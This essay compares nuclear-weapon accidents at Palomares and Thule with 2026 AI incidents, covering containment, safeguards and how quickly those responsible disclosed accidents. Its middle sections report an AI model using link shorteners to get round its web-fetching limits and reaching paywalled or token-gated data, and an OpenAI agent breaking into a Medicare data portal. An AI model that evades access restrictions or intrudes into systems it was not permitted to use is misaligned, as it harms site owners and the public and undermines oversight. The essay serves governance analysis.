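Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, argues in *The Coming Wave* (2023) that societies have rarely managed to contain a powerful technology. Containment here means control over who has a technology and what they do with it. He treats nuclear weapons as a partial exception, with an alarming history of accidents. The Palomares and Thule crashes released plutonium, but neither is known to have given another country or group a weapon or the means to build one, even though investigators never accounted for all the parts of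 the Thule bombs. The crashes therefore do little to support the claim that dangerous technologies inevitably spread.

The accidents fit better with the work of Matthijs Maas, an AI governance researcher who has applied the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea of "normal accidents" to AI. Sagan drew on the same idea. Perrow argued that when a system has many interacting parts and little slack, small faults will sometimes combine into a disaster whatever precautions people take. At Thule, cushions on a heating vent and a faulty heater led to the loss of four hydrogen bombs. An AI agent, a model that acts through software tools with little supervision, also depends on many parts that different people built.

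The comparison is less convincing for lasting damage. Plutonium mostly stays where it settles, and the amount at Palomares could not grow after the crash. Surveyors could still map it forty years later. Someone who steals an AI model's files can easily copy them, and nobody can establish how many copies exist. But while a model runs only on its developer's computers, the developer can patch it or shut it down, and contaminated soil has no equivalent remedy. Palomares is therefore a reasonable warning about a leaked model, though it understates how far the model could spread, but a poor guide to a model that misbehaves while its developer still controls it.

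The safeguards against the worst outcome also differ. One-point safety worked at Thule with no crew aboard because it was built into the bombs. AI developers have no safeguard as strong. They train models to behave well and restrict what the models can reach, but a capable model may look for a way around a restriction, which a bomb cannot do. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes how the company's model, Claude, used link-shortening services to get past limits on its web-fetching tool. In other cases, Claude reached data that a website had placed behind a token or a fee.

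Software is easier to test than bombs. Nobody could set fire to three million bombs, but a developer can run a model millions of times and record each run. Those runs would still have to resemble actual use. Copies of a model also share its flaws, so a million runs may amount to far fewer independent tests. And developers keep releasing new models, so Iklé's objection applies here too.

### Who finds out, and when

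Two AI cases from 2026 can be compared with the crashes, though neither Anthropic nor the Australian magazine Information Age makes the comparison. Both cases concern how quickly and fully the people responsible for an accident told others about it.

In June an AI agent at OpenAI, working on a request to research medical spending, broke into a data portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the timeline:

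- On 19 June the agent got into the portal and retrieved public and non-public data.
- By 12 August OpenAI's security team had documented the breach, after a review of billions of past runs.
- On 10 September OpenAI emailed Services Australia, at an address for tip-offs from the public. The agency's staff saw the message the next afternoon.
- It took nine days from that email for the news to reach the prime minister's office.

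OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

Eighty-three days passed between the breach and OpenAI's email. Such a delay was impossible at Palomares, because the villagers saw burning wreckage fall on their village. The two governments could conceal only the details. While the Navy searched for the fourth bomb, Air Force press officers were not allowed to confirm that it existed and called it "the thing that is not a bomb". After the Thule crash, the American and Danish governments claimed that the bomber had come to Greenland only because of an emergency, but documents released in the 1990s showed that the flights were routine.

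A breach by an AI agent may leave nothing for outsiders to see, and the developer may hold the only full record of it. Services Australia learned of this one because OpenAI searched its own records and then sent an email. Outsiders at least know to ask about a bomber crash, and independent scientists can still test the soil at Palomares.

Anthropic's disclosure in October had a similar limit. Some of the cases involved websites run by American government agencies, and Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. It withheld the organisations' names, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, and gave less detail than it otherwise would have. The reasons are sensible, but outsiders have little means of checking the company's judgement that the real-world impact was minimal, just as secrecy about bomb designs limits outside checks at Palomares.

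*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported that Anthropic also cut off live web access, which was behind some of the cases, for its internal evaluations. This resembles the end of airborne alert, because the company removed the exposure instead of relying on the safeguards to hold. Anthropic acted after incidents it considered minor, whereas the Strategic Air Command kept flying alert missions after Palomares.

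Australia plans to introduce legislation in 2027 that would make prompt disclosure compulsory for AI companies. A new regulator could penalise companies that fail to notify the government "rapidly" of cybersecurity incidents or that refuse independent checks of their models. The Soviet–American agreement of 1971 also required accidents to be reported, but it had no regulator to enforce this.
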